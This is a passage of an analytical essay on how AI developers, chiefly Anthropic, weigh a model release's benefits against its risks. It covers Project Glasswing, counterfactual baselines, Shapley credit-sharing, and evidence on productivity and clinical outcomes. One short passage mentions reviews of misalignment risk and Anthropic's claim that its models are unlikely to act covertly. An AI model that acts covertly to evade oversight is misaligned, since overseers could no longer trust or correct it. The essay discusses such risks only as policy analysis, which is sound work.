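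By Anthropic's own reasoning in February, its case for release should have depended more on benefits now that both ratings were higher. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), lists 11 benefits that the company claimed in August. Nine concern its own conduct, such as supporting state safety laws, publishing information about its models and working on their character and welfare. One of the nine is a restriction on customers, who can't use the models for certain kinds of surveillance and autonomous weapons. Only the other two concern what people do with the models: the restricted release of a model called Mythos Preview, and the company's work on especially beneficial uses. Anthropic again concluded that it passes a cost-benefit test.

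Mowshowitz responds that "they would think that," since the company can't be objective about its own value. Mowshowitz grants that several of the claims have merit but thinks they fall far short of what people had hoped for from Anthropic. An earlier post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that a company that has to convince only itself of a model's safety can always do so if it wants to badly enough. The objection applies even more strongly to benefits, because Anthropic's tests for dangerous capabilities can produce unwelcome results, while it has no comparable tests of whether a model does enough good.

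The best reply is that a careful company can do some things only if it builds frontier models. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace of AI development. In the February report, Anthropic adds that competitors will adopt safety practices only if these are cheap and convenient enough, and that it thinks a company under the same commercial pressure is best placed to make them so. It also expects governments to take its warnings more seriously because it builds the models. It says there are limits to what it would do to keep its position.

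There is some evidence that Anthropic's example influences other developers. It was the first company to adopt a responsible scaling policy, and several competitors now have similar frameworks. But they can also copy its decision to give up the fixed limit, so setting an example isn't always a benefit. The reply explains how Anthropic's presence at the frontier could do a lot of good, but doesn't show that it does enough to justify the risk. Mowshowitz sees both sides and thinks much depends on how the company acts in the future.

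No outside reviewer seems to have formally assessed the benefits section. METR, the independent evaluator, has published three reviews of parts of the two reports, all about risk. METR (2026) examined the February section on automated research and expected Anthropic to revise the public version afterwards. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) then covered misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they describe as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication, though it removed nothing. In November, METR reviewed automated research again, with access to far more data.

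Anthropic counts its robust safeguards among the benefits it brings. Mowshowitz reports that, in its argument about misalignment, the company thinks its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly and concedes that many of its other claims would fail if they were. If the risk is low partly because of what the models can't yet do, the safeguards deserve less credit for keeping it low.

### Project Glasswing

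The restricted release of Mythos Preview is the strongest item on the August list. The model was Anthropic's most capable when the company's *System Card* (2026) introduced it in April, and it was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Criminals could use such flaws to break into computers unless defenders fixed them first, so Anthropic gave the model only to selected defenders, in a programme called Project Glasswing. In June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

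Anthropic credits Mythos Preview with finding thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems, web browsers and open-source projects. The Next Web reports that Project Glasswing found 10,000 critical flaws in one month. Anthropic's benefit report gives a total of more than 33,000 critical and high-severity flaws, covering defenders' use of Claude in general. Adding these figures up would be a mistake because they overlap and measure different things.

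Some outside experts agreed that the programme was needed. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, called it "a big deal, and really necessary" in Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. He expected models that anyone can download to become as good at finding flaws within about six months, which would let every ransomware gang use them. Platformer's reporter, who is engaged to an Anthropic employee, acknowledged the common criticism that AI companies' warnings about their own products can work as marketing. Stamos has no obvious reason to promote Anthropic, but he was judging the need for the programme, not its results.

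A count of flaws is better evidence than a count of users, because other people can check whether each flaw exists and has been fixed. But finding a flaw prevents harm only if attackers would otherwise have used it and the fix reaches people in time. Suppose attackers would have used 100 of 10,000 flaws, causing $1 million of damage with each. Finding the same 10,000 flaws prevents $60 million of damage if fixes arrive in time for 60 of those 100, but only $20 million if they arrive in time for 20.

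Anthropic has begun to provide some of what a better estimate needs. Its *Frontier Red Team* page links to a dashboard on vulnerability disclosure and to a service that scans open-source software for maintainers who opt in. A public record of which flaws maintainers have fixed, and how quickly, would be more informative than another total.

### How limited access changes the balance

Restricting a model to defenders means fewer people benefit directly, but many more can benefit indirectly. When a web browser's maker fixes a flaw, everyone who uses the browser is a little safer, even if they have never heard of Claude. This external benefit goes partly to bystanders who would otherwise only bear the risk.

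Suppose the developer in the example gives its model to the engineers who maintain the water supply's software six months before everyone else. The clinics and the software company lose half a year of benefits, or $2.75 million. If the engineers fix enough flaws to cut the chance of the $10 billion attack in the year after general release from 1 in 500 to 1 in 1,000, the expected loss falls from $20 million to $10 million. The delay is then worth it even for a developer that only balances total benefits against total risks. It is also fairer, because the people in the region now get something from the model. The result depends on the engineers finding and fixing the right flaws within six months.

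Limited access doesn't remove the risk of misuse. In April, Anthropic learned that a few contractors had obtained a key to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview without its biological filters, The Next Web reports. Anthropic cut off the access the same day, and nobody stole the model. A developer can watch a small group of approved users more easily than the general public, but it has to be able to keep everyone else out.

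After Mythos Preview, Anthropic released one model in two forms instead of choosing between a public release and a private one. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 is the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted, for a small number of trusted partners. Ordinary customers keep most of the benefit, since a clinic's assistant, for example, rarely needs hacking skills. Legitimate specialists who aren't partners lose more. Mowshowitz calls the biological filters "draconian", and a biologist who can't get past them loses much of what makes the model useful.

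Trusted access programmes are meant to make safeguards less of an obstacle to legitimate users. The developer checks who a user is and what they need, then lifts some of the safeguards for them. Anthropic was already doing this by hand in February for users who needed an exemption from its biological filters. OpenAI's staged access to Astra's hacking abilities follows a similar approach. When OpenAI set out its case for releasing Astra in September, the staged access was still a plan, so the benefit to defenders was a forecast.

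The developer also decides who counts as a defender. A large software company is easy to identify and has lawyers who can sign an agreement. A volunteer who maintains a small but widely used open-source project may be harder to check, but could do as much good with the model. Developers that choose partners mainly for convenience, or because the partners are good customers, will miss some of the largest external benefits.

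### Benefits that Anthropic gave up

A developer can also withhold a model from customers, at least for a while. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed an internal model called Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and said it had no plans to release it. Safety may not have been the reason. Anthropic told Axios (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*) that it routinely trains exploratory versions that it never intends to release, and that Model 2 is one of them. Mowshowitz suggests that the model might be specialised for internal work, too dangerous to release, or likely to help competitors catch up. Unless the reason is known, it is hard to tell how much benefit customers lost.

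Anthropic itself benefits from Model 2. Its staff use the model heavily for programming and other work. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can stand in for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that AI has already made Anthropic's research significantly faster, though not twice as fast.

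Keeping a model internal prevents customers from misusing it, but someone could still steal it, and it could still do harm inside the company. Mowshowitz thinks the theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad, and criticises Anthropic for treating attacks by foreign governments as beyond the scope of its protections. An unreleased model therefore still puts bystanders at some risk, while no customer benefits from using it. To justify such a model, a developer has to rely on less direct benefits, such as safety research or better products later.

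The clearer sacrifice came on November 30, when Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Giving up sales is better evidence that a company takes a risk seriously than writing that a release's benefits exceed its harms. The pause also shows that Anthropic will sometimes put adequate safeguards ahead of customers' gains, even though its policy now lets it weigh the two against each other.

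Customers probably lose less from the pause than the total value of a new model, because they can keep using the old ones. Suppose the clinics and the software company already get $5.5 million a year from an existing model and would get $6.1 million from its successor. A six-month pause costs them $300,000, about a ninth of what they would lose if they had no model at all. The developer could therefore claim at most $300,000 in benefits to them for releasing the successor six months early.

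## How much of a customer's gain does a release cause?

The $300,000 that the clinics and the software company would lose in a six-month pause comes from comparing the release with a counterfactual baseline, the situation without the release. A developer needs to know this incremental benefit when it decides whether to release a model.

How much of a gain a release causes is a separate question from how to share credit for that gain among everyone who helped produce it. Sharing credit matters for praise, payment and, when the result is harm, liability. People call both questions attribution, and a developer that confuses them can make a release look much better or worse than it is.

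### Sharing the credit

Suppose a gain worth 1 requires both a developer's model and a customer's work, and neither produces anything alone. Each party can truthfully claim that the whole gain depended on it, so their claims add up to 2. If the gain also required a hospital's data, the claims would add up to 3. Each claim correctly describes what would happen if that party pulled out, but the claims can't all be shares of the same total.

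The standard way to divide the total is the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Its original purpose, according to *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021), was to divide a financial surplus fairly among the producers who had created it together. If the parties join one at a time, a party's Shapley value is the value it adds when it joins, averaged over all possible orders. Whichever of the developer and the customer joins first adds 0 and the other adds 1, so each gets one half.

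In symbols, party i's share is the sum, over every group S that doesn't include i, of

|S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where n is the number of parties, |S| is the number in the group, and v(S) is the value the group can produce alone. The fraction before the brackets is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i.

If a second developer has an equally good model, the three parties can join in six possible orders. In four of them, at least one developer joins before the customer, so the customer adds 1. In the other two, the customer joins first and the next developer adds 1. Averaged over the six orders, the customer gets two thirds and each developer gets one sixth.

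Neither developer's release changes the customer's gain here, because the customer could use the other model. A developer that counted its one-sixth share as a reason to release would be counting a benefit the customer would get anyway. If there were no rival, the release would cause the whole gain, and a developer that counted only its half share might hold back a model worth releasing.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four fairness conditions: the shares add up to the total, a party that adds nothing gets nothing, parties that contribute equally get equal shares, and the credit for two results together is the sum of the credit for each. *It Pays to Brag?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) proves that any rule satisfying these conditions can reward a worse choice, because it ignores other ways of getting the same result. Suppose a developer can either build a hospital a new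 tool worth $10 million or direct the hospital to someone else's existing tool worth $1 billion. If the existing tool needs no further work from the developer, the Shapley value gives the developer $10 million for the worse option and nothing for the better one.

The shares also depend on who counts as a party. If the customer never used the rival's model, one could reasonably leave the rival out, and the developer's share would rise from one sixth back to one half. Dividing the credit in proportion to payments would give the developer 40% in the clinic example, because it receives $2 million of the $5 million that the clinics pay. Negotiators can accept that much choice when they write a contract, but a developer shouldn't be able to choose its share of the benefits when it justifies a risk.

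### One baseline for benefits and harms

A larger invented example shows how to do the calculation for a release. Suppose that:

- customers would get $10 billion of value a year from the model
- they could get 80% of that value from rivals' models
- their own extra costs, such as adapting software and checking the model's work, would be $0.5 billion a year
- the model would be involved in an expected $1 billion of harm a year, of which $0.8 billion would happen anyway through rivals' models

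Rivals' models account for $8 billion of the value. Subtracting the customers' costs from the remaining $2 billion leaves an incremental benefit of $1.5 billion a year. The incremental harm is $0.2 billion.

| Comparison | Benefit per year | Harm per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross benefit and gross harm | $10 billion | $1 billion | 10 to 1 |
| Incremental benefit and incremental harm | $1.5 billion | $0.2 billion | 7.5 to 1 |
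| Gross benefit and incremental harm | $10 billion | $0.2 billion | 50 to 1 |
| Incremental benefit and gross harm | $1.5 billion | $1 billion | 1.5 to 1 |

The ratio of 50 to 1 is misleading because the benefits are measured against a baseline without rivals' models, while the harm is measured against a baseline that includes them. A critic of the developer can make the reverse mistake and get 1.5 to 1.

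The 10-to-1 ratio is consistent, but it describes everything people do with the model rather than what the release changes. If rivals could supply 95% of the value, the remaining $0.5 billion would only just cover the customers' costs. The release would then bring no net benefit and $0.2 billion of harm, but the gross ratio would still be 10 to 1. The release breaks even if rivals can supply 93% of the value.

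Even with one baseline, the percentage that would happen anyway can differ between benefits and harms. A rival with good safeguards may offer clinics nearly everything they need and offer criminals very little. If only 20% of the harm would happen anyway, the incremental harm is $0.8 billion, and the ratio of benefit to harm drops from 7.5:1 to less than 2:1.

A developer therefore has to know how well its rivals' safeguards work, but it usually can't. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that companies keep some safeguards confidential and that a model's behaviour doesn't reveal all of them. Companies may also exaggerate what their models can do. A developer that underestimates its rivals' safeguards or overestimates their models' abilities will attribute too much harm to its rivals and too little to its own release.

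The date of the baseline can cause the same confusion. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes a baseline with only 2023-level technology from one that includes the most dangerous models already available, and finds that developers don't consistently specify which they mean. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends asking whether AI poses risks beyond those of earlier technologies such as search engines. Either baseline can be useful, but a developer gets the 50-to-1 ratio again if it compares its clinic assistant with typing notes by hand and its help for hackers with the latest rival model.

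### Lessons from avoided emissions

Companies that sell climate-friendly products have a similar problem. A heat pump maker wants credit for the gas its customers no longer burn, even though the customers bought and run the pumps. The World Business Council for Sustainable Development (WBCSD), an association of companies, sets rules for such claims in its *Guidance on Avoided Emissions* (2025).

The baseline is the most likely situation without the product. In an example with made-up figures, a gas boiler causes 33 kg of emissions over ten years and a heat pump causes 25 kg. But 10% of new heating systems sold in the same year are heat pumps anyway, so the baseline is 0.9 · 33 + 0.1 · 25 = 32.2 kg. The seller can claim a saving of only 7.2 kg, rather than the full difference of 8 kg. People who run carbon-offset schemes call this principle additionality. For example, planting a forest counts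 only if nobody would have planted it otherwise.

WBCSD also has rules against counting the same saving twice. In one example, a company makes both electric cars and electric-car batteries. The batteries in its own cars contribute to 200,000 tons of avoided emissions, which the company leaves out of the battery division's total because the car division has already counted them. An AI developer that sells both a model and an app built on it would likewise have to count its users' gains only once.

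When several suppliers divide a saving, their shares can't add up to more than the whole. WBCSD prefers that they measure each supplier's exact contribution. If they can't, they can divide the saving in proportion to something like cost, or split it equally. WBCSD warns that any method other than exact measurement involves arbitrary choices and leaves room for cherry-picking, and it wants companies to publish the undivided figure too.

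Two other rules would be demanding for AI developers. Companies must report avoided emissions separately from their own emissions and may not subtract one from the other to claim that they do no harm to the climate. A risk-benefit determination weighs risks against benefits, so it is more important that readers can see both figures. WBCSD's method also excludes savings that a company achieves through advice, education or influence. Under such a rule, Anthropic couldn't count its advice to policymakers.

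WBCSD's rules are voluntary, and they suit heat pumps better than AI models. Heating a house for ten years is a well-defined job, whereas a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, each with its own alternatives. AI baselines also go out of date faster. WBCSD recommends recalculating a baseline every year and requires it every two to three years, but an AI developer might need to do it every few months.

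### What could customers get elsewhere?

In the worked example, rivals could supply an estimated 80% of the value, and each percentage point is worth $100 million a year, so the estimate matters a great deal. A list of models with similar test scores isn't enough to make this estimate, because customers may not treat those models as substitutes.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, using data from Microsoft's cloud service and from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between hundreds of models. Open models, which anyone can download, cost about 90% less than closed models with similar scores, but they handled less than 30% of the text on OpenRouter. New models in Anthropic's Sonnet series mostly took users from older Sonnets. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 became popular without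 an immediate fall in the use of other models.

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an earlier version of the research, found that when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, but use of models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta didn't obviously change. This comparison assumes that nothing else affected demand at the time and that the release didn't bring new users to OpenRouter.

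Evidence from price changes supports the same conclusion. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student thesis, estimates that a change in one product's price affects demand for other products in the same group (open or closed) about 15 times as strongly as demand for products in the other group. The figure is uncertain (the 95% confidence interval runs from 10 to 49), and OpenRouter is only a small part of the market.

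These findings partly support a developer's claim to credit, because customers who don't see rivals' models as substitutes would lose more if a release didn't happen. But they also suggest that the main alternative to a new Sonnet is an old Sonnet, so those customers, like the clinics, would gain only the new model's improvement over the old one. Also, the researchers measured use rather than value. A company may stay with a model because switching is a nuisance, in which case losing the model would cause a one-time loss rather than a yearly one.

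A developer should ask whether its assumptions about customers also hold for criminals. Williams and colleagues list three conditions under which weaker safeguards wouldn't add to the risk of misuse once a rival has released a dangerous model: criminals know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. They consider the first two doubtful and the third unlikely. If a developer says its customers would be stuck without its model but criminals would switch to another, it needs to explain the difference. Sometimes it can, because a clinic has to rebuild its software around a new model, while a criminal may need the model to work only once.

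### Releasing now or waiting

A release that does more good than harm may still not be the developer's best option. Suppose the benefits and harms in the worked example stay the same for three years, and three more months of work would produce a safeguard that removes 90% of the incremental harm without making the model less useful.

| Option | Incremental benefit over three years | Incremental harm | Net benefit |
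|---|---|---|---|
| Release now and never add the safeguard | $4.5 billion | $0.6 billion | $3.9 billion |
| Wait three months and release with the safeguard | $4.125 billion | $0.055 billion | $4.07 billion |
| Release now and add the safeguard after three months | $4.5 billion | $0.105 billion | $4.395 billion |

Waiting costs customers $375 million in benefits but prevents $545 million in harm. It is therefore $170 million better than releasing without the safeguard, although the benefits exceed the harms in both cases. A developer that reported only the 7.5 to 1 ratio would hide this. (Courts make a similar comparison when they ask whether a manufacturer could have chosen a safer design.)

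The advantage of waiting is fairly small and depends on the assumptions. It disappears if the safeguard takes more than about 4.4 months, or if it blocks enough legitimate work to reduce customers' incremental benefit by more than about 4%. It also disappears if rivals catch up quickly. If the release makes a difference for only one year, releasing immediately yields a net $1.3 billion, compared with $1.11 billion after a three-month wait. This is realistic, because Demirer and colleagues found that the most-used model on OpenRouter typically kept its lead for only a few months. However, a model can remain valuable even after it loses first place to customers who have built products on it.

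If the developer can add the safeguard after the release, releasing now becomes the best option. Customers get three more months of benefits, worth $375 million, while the lack of a safeguard during those months adds only $50 million in harm. Waiting would be better only if harm in that period ran at more than 7.5 times the usual rate, which could happen if criminals rushed to use the model before the developer added the safeguard.

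But a late safeguard may not work as well as an early one. A terrorist who gets instructions for a weapon in the first month will still have them in the fourth. In the example, releasing first is better than waiting only if the late safeguard prevents at least 31% of the remaining harm. If the developer has published the model's weights, it can't take back downloaded copies, so a later safeguard may prevent almost none of the remaining harm. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cautions that comparing an open model with its rivals at release doesn't settle how much harm it could eventually cause. The developer also has to keep its promise to add the safeguard while customers are already paying for the model without it.

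### If someone else would have done it

Every developer can point to the others and say that its own release adds little risk. The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* calls this an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. It gives the hypothetical example of a laboratory with such poor security that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Most people wouldn't think better of the laboratory if they learned that other laboratories were just as careless.

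The post suggests that, with three to ten leading developers, each should account for roughly a third to a tenth of the total risk. One reply disputes this with a case of three developers who each pose an independent 80% risk of catastrophe. The chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, and it would still be 96% if one of them stopped. Each developer can therefore claim to add only 3.2 percentage points, and the three claims add up to 9.6 points of a 99.2% risk. The total is far too low because any one developer is enough to cause a disaster, whereas claims to a gain add up to too much when several parties are all necessary for it.

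Williams and colleagues describe a man who works in five asbestos mines, where exposure in any two is enough to give him cancer. Each owner can say that the man would have become ill without their mine. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable. The Shapley value supports this outcome, because it gives each mine one fifth of the responsibility even though no single mine made a difference.

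This answers who should pay, but a developer deciding on a release still has to ask what its choice will change. Some defenders of AI companies address that question in reply to the LessWrong post, arguing that people join these companies because they think they can improve the odds of a good future. That argument is legitimate if rivals will do the same thing whatever the developer does, but often they won't. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they may respond to a less careful competitor, so one company's weaker safeguards can become another's reason for weakening its own. A proper baseline has to include how rivals would react to the release.

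Rivals' plans are also uncertain, and the developer should apply the same probabilities to benefits and harms. Suppose there is a 1 in 4 chance that rivals withdraw their comparable models. The release would then cause the full $1 billion of harm a year, so the expected incremental harm doubles from $0.2 billion to 0.75 · 0.2 + 0.25 · 1 = $0.4 billion. Customers would also have no comparable model to use instead. If they would then gain $8 billion from the release after their costs, the expected benefit rises to about $3.1 billion. The ratio of benefit to harm hardly changes, at about 7.8 to 1. A developer that updated only the benefits would get nearly 16 to 1.

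Small increases in risk also compound. Ten releases that each raise the risk by 10% multiply it by about 2.6. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) therefore says that companies or regulators must decide how much overall risk is tolerable before comparing each addition with that limit. Anthropic's February report includes a useful check of this kind, estimating for each danger both the risk Anthropic's own models add and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. A developer whose risk is acceptable only by the first estimate is relying on other developers to be more careful, or on the damage already having been done.

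### When a release speeds up competitors

A release can also help rivals build powerful models sooner, as Anthropic acknowledges. When Anthropic reserves computing power, for instance, suppliers respond by producing more. A developer that treats its rivals' progress as fixed ignores this effect.

If a release speeds up rivals, the calculation should include both the added harm and the benefits that rivals' customers get earlier. Suppose the release in the worked example brings forward a rival's new model by two months. If that model produces $1.5 billion in incremental benefits and $3 billion in expected harm a year, those two months add $0.25 billion in benefits and $0.5 billion in harm. The net benefit of releasing now without the safeguard falls from $3.9 billion to $3.65 billion, which is still a strong case for releasing the model over not releasing it.

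If the rival's model is much more dangerous, with an expected harm of $30 billion a year, bringing its release forward by about seven weeks would cancel the entire $3.9 billion. A developer that can't estimate this effect on timing could still work out how large it would have to be to change the decision, and publish the answer.

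## What do measurements of users' gains show?

In the worked example, customers get $10 billion of value a year from the model. A real developer would have to estimate that figure, and the estimate would depend heavily on what the developer measured. Users are the easiest thing to count, but a count such as the 10,000 scientists who used Anthropic's connectors doesn't measure what they gained. A developer could also measure the time users think they save, the amount they produce, the quality of their work or their welfare. Each of these is closer to a real benefit than the one before it, and harder to estimate.

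Gains on individual tasks usually shrink before they reach final outcomes. Programmers with AI tools write far more code but release only somewhat more software, and an AI adviser in Kenyan clinics improved clinicians' notes without clearly improving patients' health. Still, consumers in the United States alone seem to value AI at well over $100 billion a year. Nearly all of this research compares using AI with not using it, so it is much weaker evidence of how much benefit one new model adds.

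### From code to software that people use

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code, and three kinds of AI tools: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside a programmer, and agents that carry out whole tasks alone. Together, the tools raised the number of commits (saved batches of changes) by 180%. But programmers worked on only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases, the packaged versions that other people can install.

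Programmers may adopt a new tool just before they get busy, which would make the tool look better than it is. To limit this, Demirer and colleagues compared each adopter with a similarly active programmer from a year earlier. They also ran the same analysis on two products without AI. One had no lasting effect on commits and the other raised them by 23%, compared with 109% for the agents that work alongside programmers. Busy periods therefore probably explain only a small part of the increase.

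The gains shrink because people still have to review the code, fit it together and decide when to release it. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In the standard formula for such a process, with their estimates, if one stage delivers X times as much as before and people work no harder, the next stage delivers

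(0.75 / X³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

times as much. Autocomplete led programmers to write about 3.3 times as many lines of code, so the formula predicts that they would change 1.54 times as many files. The measured figure was 1.51. Even with an unlimited supply of code, the next stage would deliver only 1.59 times as much.

More software also doesn't guarantee more use. New apps have become more common in most of the four app marketplaces in the study, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of them. People may need time to find good apps. The study leaves out software that companies build for themselves or sell to other businesses, such as the clinic assistant in the invented example.

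*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a business-software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer within a year. In records on 802 programmers, the monthly number per active programmer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. Not all of that increase can safely be credited to AI. The paper's main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%, but two stricter methods suggest an increase of only 14% to 18%, which could be due to chance.

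This company was an unusually favorable setting for AI because it paid for the tools and didn't limit their use. Between July 2025 and April 2026, its monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, also rose from $42 to $856 per programmer, and the cost per pull request rose more than tenfold. The number of pull requests that each reviewer handled doubled. The study by He and colleagues didn't measure what the extra code was worth, so its results can't show whether the benefits exceeded the costs.

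The evidence on quality is mixed. At this company, the share of changes that programmers later reversed stayed flat, although the share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, cites less reassuring data from Faros AI, a software vendor, on 22,000 programmers. Individual gains persisted, but bugs per programmer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster than the gains.

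### How much time do people think they save?

Asking users how much time AI saves them takes much less work than studying their output, but their answers can be badly wrong. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. The programmers expected AI to save them 24% of their time and afterwards believed it had saved 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

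The slowdown is out of date because the programmers used models far weaker than today's. METR started another trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for programmers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, though both estimates are uncertain enough that there may have been no effect. METR thinks the true savings are probably larger, because some programmers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

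Users may still overestimate how much AI helps them. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2, depending on the wording of the question. METR examined seven people who reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see public results of the work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

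How much AI speeds up work differs from how much value it adds, because AI changes which tasks people do. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build, in one hour, an interactive chart that would otherwise have taken ten. If the chart was worth only two hours of work, the researcher would not have built it without AI, so the real gain is one hour rather than nine.

Errors of this size can reverse a developer's case. In the clinic example, the assistant saves $9 million worth of doctors' time a year and the clinics pay $5 million for it, so the clinics gain $4 million. If the $9 million came from a survey in which doctors reported twice their actual savings, the assistant would save only $4.5 million, and the clinics would lose $500,000 a year.

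### Better notes or healthier patients?

The best evidence on a real AI assistant for clinics comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Its tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes during a visit and warn them of possible mistakes. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool. Independent doctors who read the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. Every clinician who used the tool and answered a survey said it improved their care.

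Patients' own reports were less clear. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Several of Korom's co-authors worked for OpenAI, which had an interest in the result, though they published this inconclusive finding.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports on a later trial at Penda that randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool and followed 9,691 patients. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that AI prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures to one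 more. Expert reviewers again preferred the notes and treatment plans that clinicians had written with AI.

The trial therefore neither proves nor rules out a benefit to patients' health. Few treatments failed in either group, and Penda's care was already fairly good. Agweyu and colleagues say that detecting a modest effect on hospitalisations and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. Running the model cost only about 4 cents per patient, so if it prevents five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, preventing each one costs $8. Spending on antibiotics also fell by about 15 cents per patient, which more than covered the cost of the model. A clinic could reasonably use the tool on this evidence, but the trial doesn't support a developer citing thousands of cured patients to justify a risk.

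*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why better notes may not mean better care. At two clinics in Nigeria, health workers wrote a plan for each patient, then revised it after advice from an AI model. A doctor on site examined the same patient and later judged both plans without knowing which was which. Across 660 visits, the health workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients and said they found the advice helpful.

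Academic doctors who only read the notes preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests also showed no significant increase in the detection of malaria, anaemia or urinary infections. The notes leave out whatever a health worker failed to notice, so someone who judges care by the notes may miss the same things. The health workers also didn't filter the advice well, since they were only slightly more likely than chance to follow the recommendations that brought their plans closer to the doctors' own.

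### Wages and hours in Denmark

If AI makes workers more productive, they might earn more or work less. Humlum and Vestergaard tested this in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* by surveying 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations in late 2023 and 2024 and linking their answers to official employment records. In a newer version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), they again found no effect on earnings or recorded hours two years after the launch of ChatGPT, and ruled out average effects larger than 2%. The result was the same even for workers who reported large gains.

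Official earnings records avoid workers' errors in judging their own productivity, but they measure only the gain that reaches workers as pay. An employer may keep the rest as profit or pass it to customers through lower prices. Someone with fixed hours may also use the saved time to do the job better. Humlum and Vestergaard did find employers reorganising work and creating new tasks, such as checking AI's output, and some people who used AI had moved into better-paid occupations. The two-year period also ended before programming agents became common.

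### What would people accept to give up AI?

Most consumers use AI for free, so their spending is a poor measure of their gains. Economists instead try to measure consumer surplus, the difference between the most a person would pay for something and its actual price. Someone who would pay up to $30 a month for a $20 subscription has a monthly surplus of $10. If the subscription were free, the surplus would be $30.

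Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes a newspaper article in which the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that Americans got about $97 billion in consumer surplus from generative AI in 2024. To get this figure, Collis multiplied 82.3 million users by an average value of $98 a month and by 12 months. The companies' US revenue from these tools was about $7 billion, so consumers received roughly 93% of the combined total.

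Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (*What is Generative AI Worth?*, 2026) have since published higher estimates of $116 billion a year for July 2025 and $172 billion for March 2026. They offered each respondent a random amount between $1 and $500 to give up all AI tools for a month. From the answers, they estimated the share of users who would refuse each amount and plotted these shares as a curve. The area under the curve, up to $500, is the average monthly value per user, which was $124.50 in March 2026. They multiplied this by 115 million users and 12 months to get $172 billion.

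A small group accounts for much of the total. Half of users would accept about $11 to give up every AI tool for a month. The 12% who refused even $500 contribute about 0.12 · 500 = $60 to the average, or nearly half of it. The total is therefore sensitive to a few answers, though these may be accurate, since a few people may really depend on AI. The true value could be higher, because some people would have refused $1,000 too, or lower, because the choice was hypothetical and people may turn down imaginary money more readily than real money.

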